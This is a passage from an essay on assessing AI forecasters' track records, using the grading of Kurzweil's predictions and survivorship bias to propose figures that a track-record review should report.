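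Even a fixed set of grades can give different scores, depending on how the grades are combined. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot reports that 12% of the grades were "true", another 12% "weakly true" and 52% "false". Luu instead averaged the grades for each statement, and found that only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true".

He argues that pooling the grades is meaningless because volunteers skipped statements. This objection is serious for the 2009 results, which by his count contained only 506 grades, or about three per statement, but weaker for 2019, when 24 of the 34 volunteers graded everything. Averaging also pulls scores towards the middle. If 20 of 34 people call a statement "true" and the other 14 can't decide, the average rounds to "weakly true". Only about 30% of the statements average out to "false", although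 52% of the individual grades were "false". The 3% figure is not a measure of Kurzweil's accuracy.

Kurzweil accused his critics of selection bias, with some justification. One had listed only three accurate predictions and five false ones, which would make his hit rate 38%. But Armstrong's volunteers graded predictions from the whole book in random order, and they still put his score at less than half of the 86% he claimed. The volunteers were not a random sample of readers. They came from LessWrong and a futurology forum, and only nine of the 18 who signed up took part, according to a companion post also called *Assessing Kurzweil*. Their grades are good evidence against the 86% figure, but the correct figure remains very uncertain.

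### Measured, bounded and unknown

For AI, disagreement between graders is the best-measured part of the distortion. Kurzweil's scores suggest that it can exceed 50 percentage points when predictions are vague. The State of AI Report's two lists show exactly how strongly one publisher selected for its own successes. Lehmann measured the effect of early arrivals on Metaculus, though not specifically for AI questions, and AI Impacts roughly estimated how much earlier people's predicted dates are when they volunteer them.

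Researchers can only put bounds on other parts of the distortion, and only where someone started with a complete list, as with the Long-Term Future Fund's grants and the theory agendas of 2023. Even those bounds don't cover work that never made it onto the list.

Nobody knows whether wrong AI forecasts disappear faster than right ones, how many forecasts people made privately, or how strongly audiences favour a forecaster's successes when deciding whom to remember. Correcting the reputations of famous forecasters would require knowing all three, so any precise correction is a guess.

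The first of these gaps would be fairly easy to fill. A researcher could measure r/w, rather than assume it, by collecting old AI forecasts from archived pages, having people grade them without knowing which are still online, and then checking which are. If 80% of right forecasts and 60% of wrong ones were still online, a sample of about 80 of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. The result would apply only to pages that an archive had saved.

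### What a track-record review should report

Published reviews rarely give readers enough figures to judge these errors. Kong and colleagues propose a checklist for financial AI research in which the basic requirements are pass or fail. One of them is that a test must cover every company that existed at the time. A review of AI forecasters needs a similar minimum standard. The example below uses the forecaster with 60 forecasts and supposes that a second, stricter grader accepts only 18 of the 24 successes.

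| Figure to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule for inclusion, and when the reviewer fixed it | All dated AI forecasts from 2015 to 2020, fixed before grading |
| Forecasts known or estimated to exist | 60 |
| Forecasts found | 40 |
| Settled, open and impossible to score | 40, 0 and 0 |
| Hit rate under a lenient and a strict reading | 60% and 45% |
| Forecasts on which the graders agreed | 34 of 40 |
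| Range allowing for missing forecasts, lenient reading | 40% to 73% |
| Range allowing for missing forecasts, strict reading | 30% to 63% |
| Missing failures needed to fall behind a rival on 50% | 9 on the lenient reading |
| Hit rate of a simple rule on the same forecasts | 50% |

On the strict reading, the forecaster is already behind the rival's 50%, if the rival's score stays the same. A reviewer should therefore grade both people on both readings before ranking them. The reviewer should also report Brier scores and calibration if the forecasts have probabilities, and group forecasts that depend on the same cause.

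The simple rule in the last row might be "the current trend will continue". To test an investment strategy, Daniel and colleagues similarly recommend running random strategies on the same data. If the surviving questions are unusually easy, the rule will also score well, which makes the forecaster's score less impressive. This comparison does not detect a forecaster who deleted only their own mistakes.

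A forecaster's record is much easier to review when the forecasts are in a single public list. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) began an annual review of a list that Brooks had fixed a year earlier, with dates running to 2050. A reviewer who grades that list knows how many forecasts it contains and has to decide only which are still open and how strictly to read them. If a forecaster's statements are scattered across interviews and deleted posts, a reviewer may be unable to estimate the total. The review should then give the number of forecasts found and the number that were right, and describe the hit rate as that of the surviving forecasts rather than the forecaster's overall hit rate.
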